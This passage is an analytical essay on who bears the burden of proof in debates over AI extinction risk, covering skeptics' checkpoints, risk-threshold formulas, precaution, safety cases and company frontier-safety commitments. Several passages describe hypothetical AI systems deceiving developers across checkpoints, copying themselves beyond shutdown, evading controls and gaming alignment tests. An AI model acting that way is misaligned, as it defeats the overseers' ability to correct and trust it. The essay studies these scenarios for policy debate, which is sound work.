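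The rule also does not specify how probable a danger must be before anyone acts on it. The person who started at 1 in 1,000 would need a ratio of only about 10 to reach a 1 percent chance, which Bengio already considers too high to ignore.

### Extinction would take many steps

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, describes extinction by a rogue AI as possible but "an extremely unlikely scenario". The researchers dispute the comparison with species, pointing out that less intelligent species have destroyed more intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species.

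When one species does wipe out another, they say, it competes with it for resources, hunts it, or alters its climate or habitat. They argue that AI cannot currently do any of these to humans:

- People provide AI with its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only after companies had automated everything from mining and shipping to the building of power plants.
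- It could kill people directly only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, which governments can decline to hand over.
- Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

Richards and colleagues call these points "checkpoints", where people could see the danger coming and intervene. A catastrophe that needs many separate steps is less probable than any one of them, which is a good reason to distrust a long chain of theory. By naming the checkpoints, these skeptics have also said in advance what would make them more worried, so advocates know what they need to show.

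Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that people can't count on the checkpoints. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has taken a side in the dispute.) Once a superintelligence existed, it might make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself so widely that nobody could switch it off. It would be safer to stop before building one, but developers would have to recognise the danger beforehand and everyone would have to agree to stop. New models have shown abilities nobody predicted, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

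The reply about stopping beforehand is more convincing because it is based on how developers have behaved. The reply about what happens afterwards relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A superintelligent system would presumably be an excellent hacker, but hacking a bank doesn't keep a copper mine running, and Richards and colleagues doubt that a system could do without human labour any time soon.

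Having many checkpoints helps less if they would fail together. Suppose there are five, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. But if a system that deceived its developers at one checkpoint would deceive them at the rest, the chance stays close to 1 in 5. Skeptics who rely on checkpoints need to show that a single failure wouldn't defeat them all.

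Richards and colleagues also argue in their Noema essay that governments and researchers can deal with only so many problems at once, so making extinction a global priority would draw effort away from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that this has happened, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. A warning can also be true even if it distracts from other problems, so the argument about attention is about how much evidence a given response requires. Richards and colleagues are fairly consistent about this. They support some research on extinction now, but would want a more credible threat before ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war.

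### Permission to innovate

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) that governments should let people experiment with new technology by default, and that "the burden of proof rests on those who favor precautionary regulation". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he applies this rule to AI. He says critics who suggest that an AI product might be risky must prove it, using an analysis that counts the product's benefits as well as its dangers.

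Whately shared this presumption against restrictions, but Thierer's reasons are more practical. He thinks people find out what is wrong with a technology mainly by using it, so a regulator who forbids its use also keeps people from discovering faults that nobody had predicted. Mistaken rules are also hard to get rid of. He cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of American federal regulations had never been updated. Customers complain and sue when a company sells a faulty product, but hardly anybody knows what they have missed when a regulator blocks a good one.

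*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar case to lawyers, arguing that forecasts about technology are so unreliable that legislators should hold back and let judges develop the law case by case. That may be sensible for harms that leave someone able to sue. But judges normally hear a case after somebody has been hurt, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring one. Thierer's argument from trial and error has the same limit, since people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it.

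Thierer recognises this to some extent. He says permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position" and accepts precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons. In the 2022 essay, he reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life. The "or" matters because, if a harm needs only one of these qualities, extinction qualifies and superintelligence would be an exception to Thierer's own default. If the harm must also be probable and immediate, advocates would have to prove nearly their whole case before a government could act.

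The rest of his work points to the stricter reading. *The high price of regulating AI*, on the R Street Institute's website, summarises his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". In the 2016 book he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Nobody could provide such evidence for extinction until it was too late to act on it. His default works well for drones and home genetic tests, two of the book's examples, because people could still correct a mistake with either.

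### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more specific reason for placing the burden on advocates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base costly decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate.

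- **Past cases.** Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable history to draw on.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can count small asteroid impacts and calculate how often large ones should occur. The future of AI depends on invention and politics, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.
- **A track record.** Someone who has forecast elections well may deserve trust about the next election. That record says little about whether they exaggerate very rare dangers.

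They support the point about track records with a calculation. It compares two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it accurately, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. The first is better, but they disagree only about very rare events, so their average scores are almost identical. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the gap under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, is about ε², and the number of forecasts needed to detect it grows as 1/ε⁴. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the luck of getting easy or hard questions would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand would be enough. That is still far more than a person could answer, so the objection holds.

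Estimates of the risk do vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a footnote that advocates must defend their high estimates of danger because they use them to justify limiting people's freedom, and "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". Their argument rests on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Aguirre's argument from consent is similar in form, but he objects to companies imposing a danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments imposing a restriction.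 Neither objection refutes the other, and a legislature may be unable to satisfy both.

A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The claim that it would increase risk is also a forecast, so they would need past cases, a theory or a track record to support it. They could withdraw it and say only that nobody has justified the restrictions. The reader also questioned their advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and asked whether those policies should also help if the risk were high.

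A skeptic can rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to past cases or on the false alarms Andreessen cites, but has trouble using both. If extinction by AI is unlike anything that has happened before, the history of scares about radio and electric lighting can't show that it is improbable.

### Resilience before restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily small. The uncertainty is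 a good reason to do more research, but it doesn't determine what governments should do by default until the results come in, which Narayanan and Kapoor also address.

Some skeptics expect ordinary use to expose most faults early. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but these skeptics regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly by examining the system's internals. Their argument is more plausible if companies adopt AI slowly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes that adoption will be slow in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Amodei's observation that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies supports the group's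 position.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals and power grids would get better defences against hackers, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, because it concentrates power and fails badly once somebody gets around it. Many of their measures would be useful whoever is right about superintelligence. But their support for open-source AI depends on their own view of the technology, since they admit that spreading it would risk "unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if such a thing is possible.

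Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and malice, so society can address those failings without studying doomsday scenarios. They answer that someone would have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Resilience also requires studying them, since nobody can prepare a power grid for an attack they haven't considered. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

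In May 2026 they returned to the burden of proof in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They still place it on those who propose restrictions, but now say more clearly that the standard of proof should vary. They describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it responds to harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, it restricts someone other than those directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by using emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, and they don't object much to voluntary testing before release.

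Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of encryption, which is better evidence than a list of old panics because one can compare the restrictions with what happened after they ended. The American government once considered encryption software dangerous, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is only one case, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some degree, at great cost, because enriched uranium is hard to get. They think AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect restrictions to gain little time because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

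They concede that American governments have done little to build resilience. An advocate can fairly say that a policy nobody is carrying out shouldn't count as a less restrictive alternative. The skeptics answer that officials should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is true, but it could take longer than the few months they think restrictions would gain.

The 2026 essay is mostly about misuse, where a hacker or terrorist does the harm and the AI company only supplied the tool. Loss of control is different, because a company whose own system escaped would be directly responsible. An ordinary law requiring developers to test for loss of control before releasing a model would be precautionary, but it would have neither of the other two features. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, its supporters would therefore need less evidence than someone who wanted to ban open models by emergency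 decree. A prohibition on superintelligence would be harder to justify, even if a legislature passed it in the normal way, because Kapoor and Narayanan also ask whether a less restrictive measure would work. Its supporters would have to explain why mandatory testing wasn't enough.

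## Do the stakes settle who has to prove their case?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Few failures could be worse than human extinction, so he concludes that people who dismiss the risk from AI need a far stronger case than people who ask others to take it seriously. He says that anyone who finds this unfair has not understood a basic principle of risk management.

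### An editorial and a space shuttle

Price was responding to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that talk of an all-powerful AI spurs countries to compete for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them, and that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, so neither is evidence that extinction is unlikely. Price objects most to the editorial's dismissal of the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". He argues that a journal without expertise comparable to that of the scientists giving the warnings was in no position to rule them out, though he doesn't say that the scientists are right.

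His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in the booster rockets had failed because of the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had predicted this and spent hours the night before arguing for a delay. Their managers agreed at first but overruled them after a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Price adds that NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

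According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA normally required each contractor to certify in writing that its equipment was ready to fly. On the eve of the launch, the burden of proof shifted to Thiokol's engineers, who could not prove that flying in the cold was unsafe, and the launch went ahead. The Commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed, so poor communication contributed to the disaster as well as a lack of caution.

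Price doesn't mention that NASA could have removed the danger to Challenger just by waiting for warmer weather, and would have lost little by doing so. A long halt to AI development would mean losing much more, and nobody knows how much danger it would remove.

Price then asks how much risk from AI would be acceptable. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" for AI. It is crude partly because the airline figure is a risk per flight, and he doesn't say whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a single model, a year of development or the whole undertaking.

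### How probable the danger has to be

Price's rule leaves out what a precaution costs and how well it works. A short calculation can include both. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous.
- *L* is the loss if it is dangerous and nobody restricts it.
- *e* is the share of that loss that a restriction would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of restricting a technology that was safe, which consists mostly of the benefits people would miss.

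If a government permits the technology, the expected loss is *pL*. If it restricts the technology, it still suffers the part of the loss that the restriction fails to prevent, and it pays *C* if the alarm was false. Restriction is the better choice when

*p*(1 − *e*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*C* < *peL*. As long as *C* + *eL* is positive, this means that

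*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eL*)

Suppose the restriction works perfectly (*e* = 1) and a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (*C* = 1, *L* = 99). The threshold is then 1/100, so the government should restrict the technology if the danger is more than 1 percent likely. If *L* is 9,999, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent, which illustrates Price's principle.

The threshold rises quickly when the restriction works badly:

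| Share of the loss prevented (*e*) | Threshold if *L* = 99 | Threshold if *L* = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% |
| 0 or less | never worth it | never worth it |

An advocate who shows that the stakes are a hundred times higher lowers the threshold about a hundredfold, but a skeptic can reverse this by showing that the restriction would prevent only 1 percent of the loss. If the restriction itself adds danger, *e* is negative, so no probability can justify the restriction and a larger *L* strengthens the case against it.

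The formula sets a standard of proof, which is how probable the danger has to be, but it doesn't determine who has to supply the evidence. Price conflates the two. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms in order to miss few heart attacks, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals in order to convict few innocent people. He concludes that when one kind of error is worse, the burden of proof should be heavier on one side. But in American civil suits, where less is at stake than in criminal trials, the standard is lower and the claimant still carries the burden. In the AI debate, higher stakes could lower the standard that safety advocates have to meet and still leave the burden on them.

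### Pascal's mugging

As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster could demand almost any precaution. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) illustrates this problem, which Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the promise is worth 100 happy days on average. The money in his wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

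Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger wants Pascal to buy him a pint. This mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it, so he doesn't need magic.

Price replies that experts' estimates of the chance of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer for now, but it makes his argument depend on those estimates as well as on the stakes. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which people consider reasonable even though one vote rarely decides an election.

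Another way out is to limit *L*. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to the argument that governments should protect the vast number of people who might live in the future, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think a democratic government can't use the argument, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes.

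But if *L* covers only the 8 billion people now alive, Price's aviation figure is hard to defend. Even if a restriction works perfectly, a threshold of 1 in 10 million is right only if a false alarm would do about one ten-millionth as much harm as extinction, which is equivalent to about 800 deaths. Many more people could die waiting for a medicine that AI would have discovered.

### What delay costs

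Illness, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might save many of them, so declining to build it isn't a safe default. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison of building it to Russian roulette, and instead compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by reversing ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

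(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent by the same calculation.

The model counts only the remaining years of people who already exist. By that measure, killing 97 percent of them so that the rest could live another 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A further weakness of Bostrom's comparison with surgery is that a patient decides only for himself, whereas AI developers, as Aguirre complained, have not asked humanity.

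The statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in his later models, waiting is the better choice when time makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about nine years, after which the risk is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is only about eight months. Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most after developers had built the system but before they fully deployed it, because they could then study the actual system.

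Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers people face while they wait. It finds that a risk of a few percent, a figure between Price's and Bostrom's, could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

The acceptable risk is therefore 1 in 10 million for Price, a few percent for Binder and up to 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model. Price's figure is low because he doesn't weigh any benefits against the danger, and Bostrom's is high because he assumes enormous benefits and leaves out future generations. All three take the stakes seriously but disagree about what they are, so appealing to the stakes can't settle their dispute.

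### Restrictions that add danger

A restriction could also increase the danger. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the Center for AI Safety's statement, argues that rules against rogue AI would cement the power of the companies that already control the technology. Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could backfire:

- It might exempt national security, moving the work into military programmes with less public oversight.
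- It might drive development to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced suddenly once the pause ended.
- The apparatus for enforcing a worldwide ban might push governments towards totalitarianism.

These possibilities affect different parts of the formula. A licensing law that let a few firms charge high prices would raise *C*. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a restriction that made one more likely would prevent less of the total loss, and *e* could fall below zero.

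Advocates can try to design a restriction that avoids this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries and making the laboratories disclose more. Such a plan addresses the complaint about entrenched firms better than a licensing law would, but it needs cooperation from governments that might prefer to get ahead. Leaving AI unrestricted could also concentrate power, since one company might build superintelligence long before its rivals. Skeptics therefore need to weigh the dangers of restriction against the dangers of leaving AI unrestricted.

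### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak one. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures", but it doesn't place the burden of proof on anyone. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote in 1998, contains a stronger one. It says that whoever proposes a risky activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

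The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle but thinks the strong ones lead "in no direction at all". They require regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, but regulation might cause harm too, so they forbid both the activity and the rule against it. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. American officials worried that if tighter limits on arsenic made tap water too expensive, people would dig private wells containing even more arsenic.

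Sunstein explains the precautionary principle's appeal partly by loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. People notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the harm it might prevent. The same criticism applies to a rule that forbids superintelligence because it might kill people, if forbidding it might also let people die of diseases it could have cured.

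*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong principle as a way of making firms research the risks of their products. Sunstein himself cites a related argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, that the people who propose an activity are best able to produce information about it. This is a better reason than the size of the stakes for placing a burden of production on AI companies, and it would hold even if the worst outcome were fairly mild. But it doesn't show how safe a product must be, and Sunstein says that when the burden is reversed, everything depends on what the people who bear it have to show.

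His criticism refutes a rule that forbids any activity that might cause harm, but it doesn't apply to the threshold formula, because the formula includes the harm from restricting an activity as well as the harm from permitting it. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines on precaution, which Sunstein mostly approves of, officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

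### Working without a number

The formula needs a value for *p*, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can supply a reliable one. Price answers that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that decision-makers have to use them anyway when doing nothing is one of the options. NASA had no large trials to rely on either, but its engineers had flown and tested the shuttle's seals, and no one can do that with a superintelligence.

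Sunstein returned to the problem in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein includes AI among the cases that some people think fit this description. He later asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

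One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense under three conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care little about what they would give up, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. AI may meet the first and third, but Sunstein warns that removing its worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. When a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he still considers strong protective measures reasonable, though he does not say that governments must adopt them.

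People who disagree about the exact probability of the danger may still agree on a range. Suppose everyone accepts that it is between 1 and 10 percent. If the threshold is 0.01 percent, the government should restrict the technology, and if it is 50 percent, the government should permit it. Who carries the burden of proof doesn't matter in either case. If the threshold is 5 percent, it falls within the range and the formula gives no answer. The government then needs a default, and whoever wants to depart from it has to narrow the range.

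### Investigating and banning

A danger can be probable enough to investigate long before it is probable enough to justify a ban. Take the example in which *C* = 1, *e* = 1 and *L* = 99, so that a restriction is worthwhile above 1 percent. Suppose that a research programme costs 0.01, never raises a false alarm, and has an even chance of exposing a real danger in time for a restriction to prevent the whole loss. The research is worth its cost when

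*p* × 0.5 × 99 > 0.01

which is true of any probability above about 0.02 percent. A danger with a probability of 0.1 percent would therefore justify the research but not the restriction.

Price's argument supports the low bar for investigating. He asks people to "keep an eye on" unlikely disasters, and he criticises Nature's editors for wanting serious people to stop discussing one. He goes further only with the aviation figure, which would rule out building a system unless its risk were extremely low. Justifying that limit requires an estimate of what people would lose without the system, and he gives none.

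The distinction also answers part of the argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which says that industry leaders who believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. A leader who thought the danger improbable, or some years away, could sign a statement calling for more attention to it and keep the data centres running, but one who thought it both likely and close would have much more trouble justifying keeping them open.

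Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a similar view of AI. It advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks but calls it crucial that they also understand existential risk.

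Research can replace restriction only if the results arrive in time and somebody acts on them. Bostrom makes this point about safety tests, whose value depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to delay a launch when a system fails them. The engineers at Thiokol had already done the research and warned their managers about the seals six months before the Challenger launch.

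## What evidence would meet either burden, and has any arrived?

Thiokol's engineers could test a seal in the cold, but nobody can run a similar test for human extinction. Advocates could not demonstrate an extinction until it happened, and skeptics would have to examine everything an AI system might ever do to demonstrate that it was safe.

### The devil's proof

Lawyers call an impossible requirement of this kind a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Someone might find evidence that the devil exists, but no number of failed searches can show that he doesn't.

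The problem comes up in patent law. Suppose a company patents a way of making something and a rival starts selling the same thing. The company would normally have to prove that the rival used the patented process, but it can't see inside the rival's factory. A legal system can shift the burden to the rival by presuming that it used the patented process unless it shows otherwise. Or it can leave the burden in place and give the company a right of discovery, which forces the rival to hand over information.

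Shifting the burden of proof works for patents because the rival knows how it makes its product. It doesn't help with AI if the standard is certainty, because no developer has a proof of safety. Discovery is more promising, because giving outsiders access to developers' test results, transcripts and incident records would help whichever side has to make its case. The standard of proof can also be lowered from certainty to something achievable.

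Testing alone won't reach even a fairly modest standard. Suppose each run of a system has a probability *q* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *q*, a developer needs about

*n* = 3/*q*

runs without a disaster. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 clean runs. But if the company plans a million runs and wants the chance of any disaster to stay below 0.1 percent, the risk per run has to be about one in a billion, which would take 3 billion clean tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use.

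Advocates also need a lighter burden of proof, because they can't show an extinction. They can show events that would have to come before one, such as a system evading its developers' controls to pursue a goal nobody gave it. This substitute is fair only if skeptics agree to count such events as evidence when they happen.

### How a safety case replaces proof

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument by a developer that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Six British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to AI. Their developer has to:

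1. describe the whole system, including the people and software around the AI, and say where it will run;
2. replace "it won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model copying itself off the company's servers;
3. justify any assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves can't steal the model;
4. divide the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the filter that monitors it;
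5. argue that each part is unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself;
6. argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

The developer then has to show that one system, in one setting and for a limited period, has a probability of causing catastrophe below a stated threshold (Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1 percent as an example). That claim is much narrower than "this will never cause a disaster". When the period ends, the developer has to make the case again. Critics also benefit, because they can attack a particular step without having to show that the system will kill anyone.

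The second step is the easiest to get wrong, since a developer can't rule out an outcome that nobody thought to list. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, so that they hear both sides as a court would.

### An argument from inability

The simplest safety case argues that a system is too weak to do serious harm. Suppose a developer claims its model couldn't break into a power company's computers, even if anyone could use it without restrictions. A red team, whose members act as attackers, lists the ways the model or a criminal using it might get in. The team then designs practice tasks that any model capable of the real attack should be able to do. The developer trains the model on those tasks so that it doesn't fail merely for lack of practice. If it still fails, and nothing is likely to improve it during the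 period the safety case covers, the developer concludes that the model can't carry out the real attack.

Clymer and colleagues identify several ways this can go wrong. The red team won't think of every strategy. Users can connect a model to other software, known as scaffolding, that lets it do things it couldn't do alone, and the testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding. The developer can claim only that its red team is about as inventive as the attackers. Also, failing a task shows that a model lacks an ability only if the training would have brought that ability out. Clymer and colleagues consider failure strong evidence if the model has studied worked examples, and weaker evidence if it has learned by trial and error.

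The argument also stops working once models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely next on controls around the system, then on evidence that it behaves well even when it could do harm, and eventually on the judgement of other AI systems. They think the later arguments will probably need fundamental research advances.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer or government says in advance what it will do if someone makes a specific finding. People can agree to one without agreeing on how likely the finding is. A skeptic who is sure that AI will never hack a bank by itself gives up nothing by accepting restrictions that apply only if it does. The commitment also makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the result. One forecasting study similarly asked skeptics beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

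OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains commitments of this kind. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, the company must have adequate safeguards before release, and if it reaches "Critical", the company must have them during development too. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

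OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is too weak to be a dangerous hacker, and has to show that its safeguards are good enough. That is how an if-then commitment should work, but OpenAI chose the threshold, interpreted the tests and wrote the safeguard rules itself. Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready, as well as plans to update the policies periodically. Because a company can change both the threshold and what it must do on reaching it, its commitment is weaker than a legal requirement.

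On 30 November, the heads of two companies proposed further rules, both quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Amodei promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase.

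OpenAI's proposal puts a heavier burden on developers, because the limit stays where it is until they can justify raising it. But someone would have to measure how much smarter than people a system is, and decide how much confidence is enough. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply, because once the company has decided that a model advances the frontier, it only has to check dates.

### Who has to be persuaded

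On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went beyond its framework's thresholds in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers can't foresee.

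*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for the whole life of a model, with one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

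These rules put the burden of persuasion on the training team, since one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. They are stricter than the measures Amodei listed in June, under which a developer with inconclusive results could go ahead. But the reviewers work for OpenAI, and members of the public who doubt the company's judgement have no veto. In November, OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

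In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that AI companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, the companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but is giving her own views, adds that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions.

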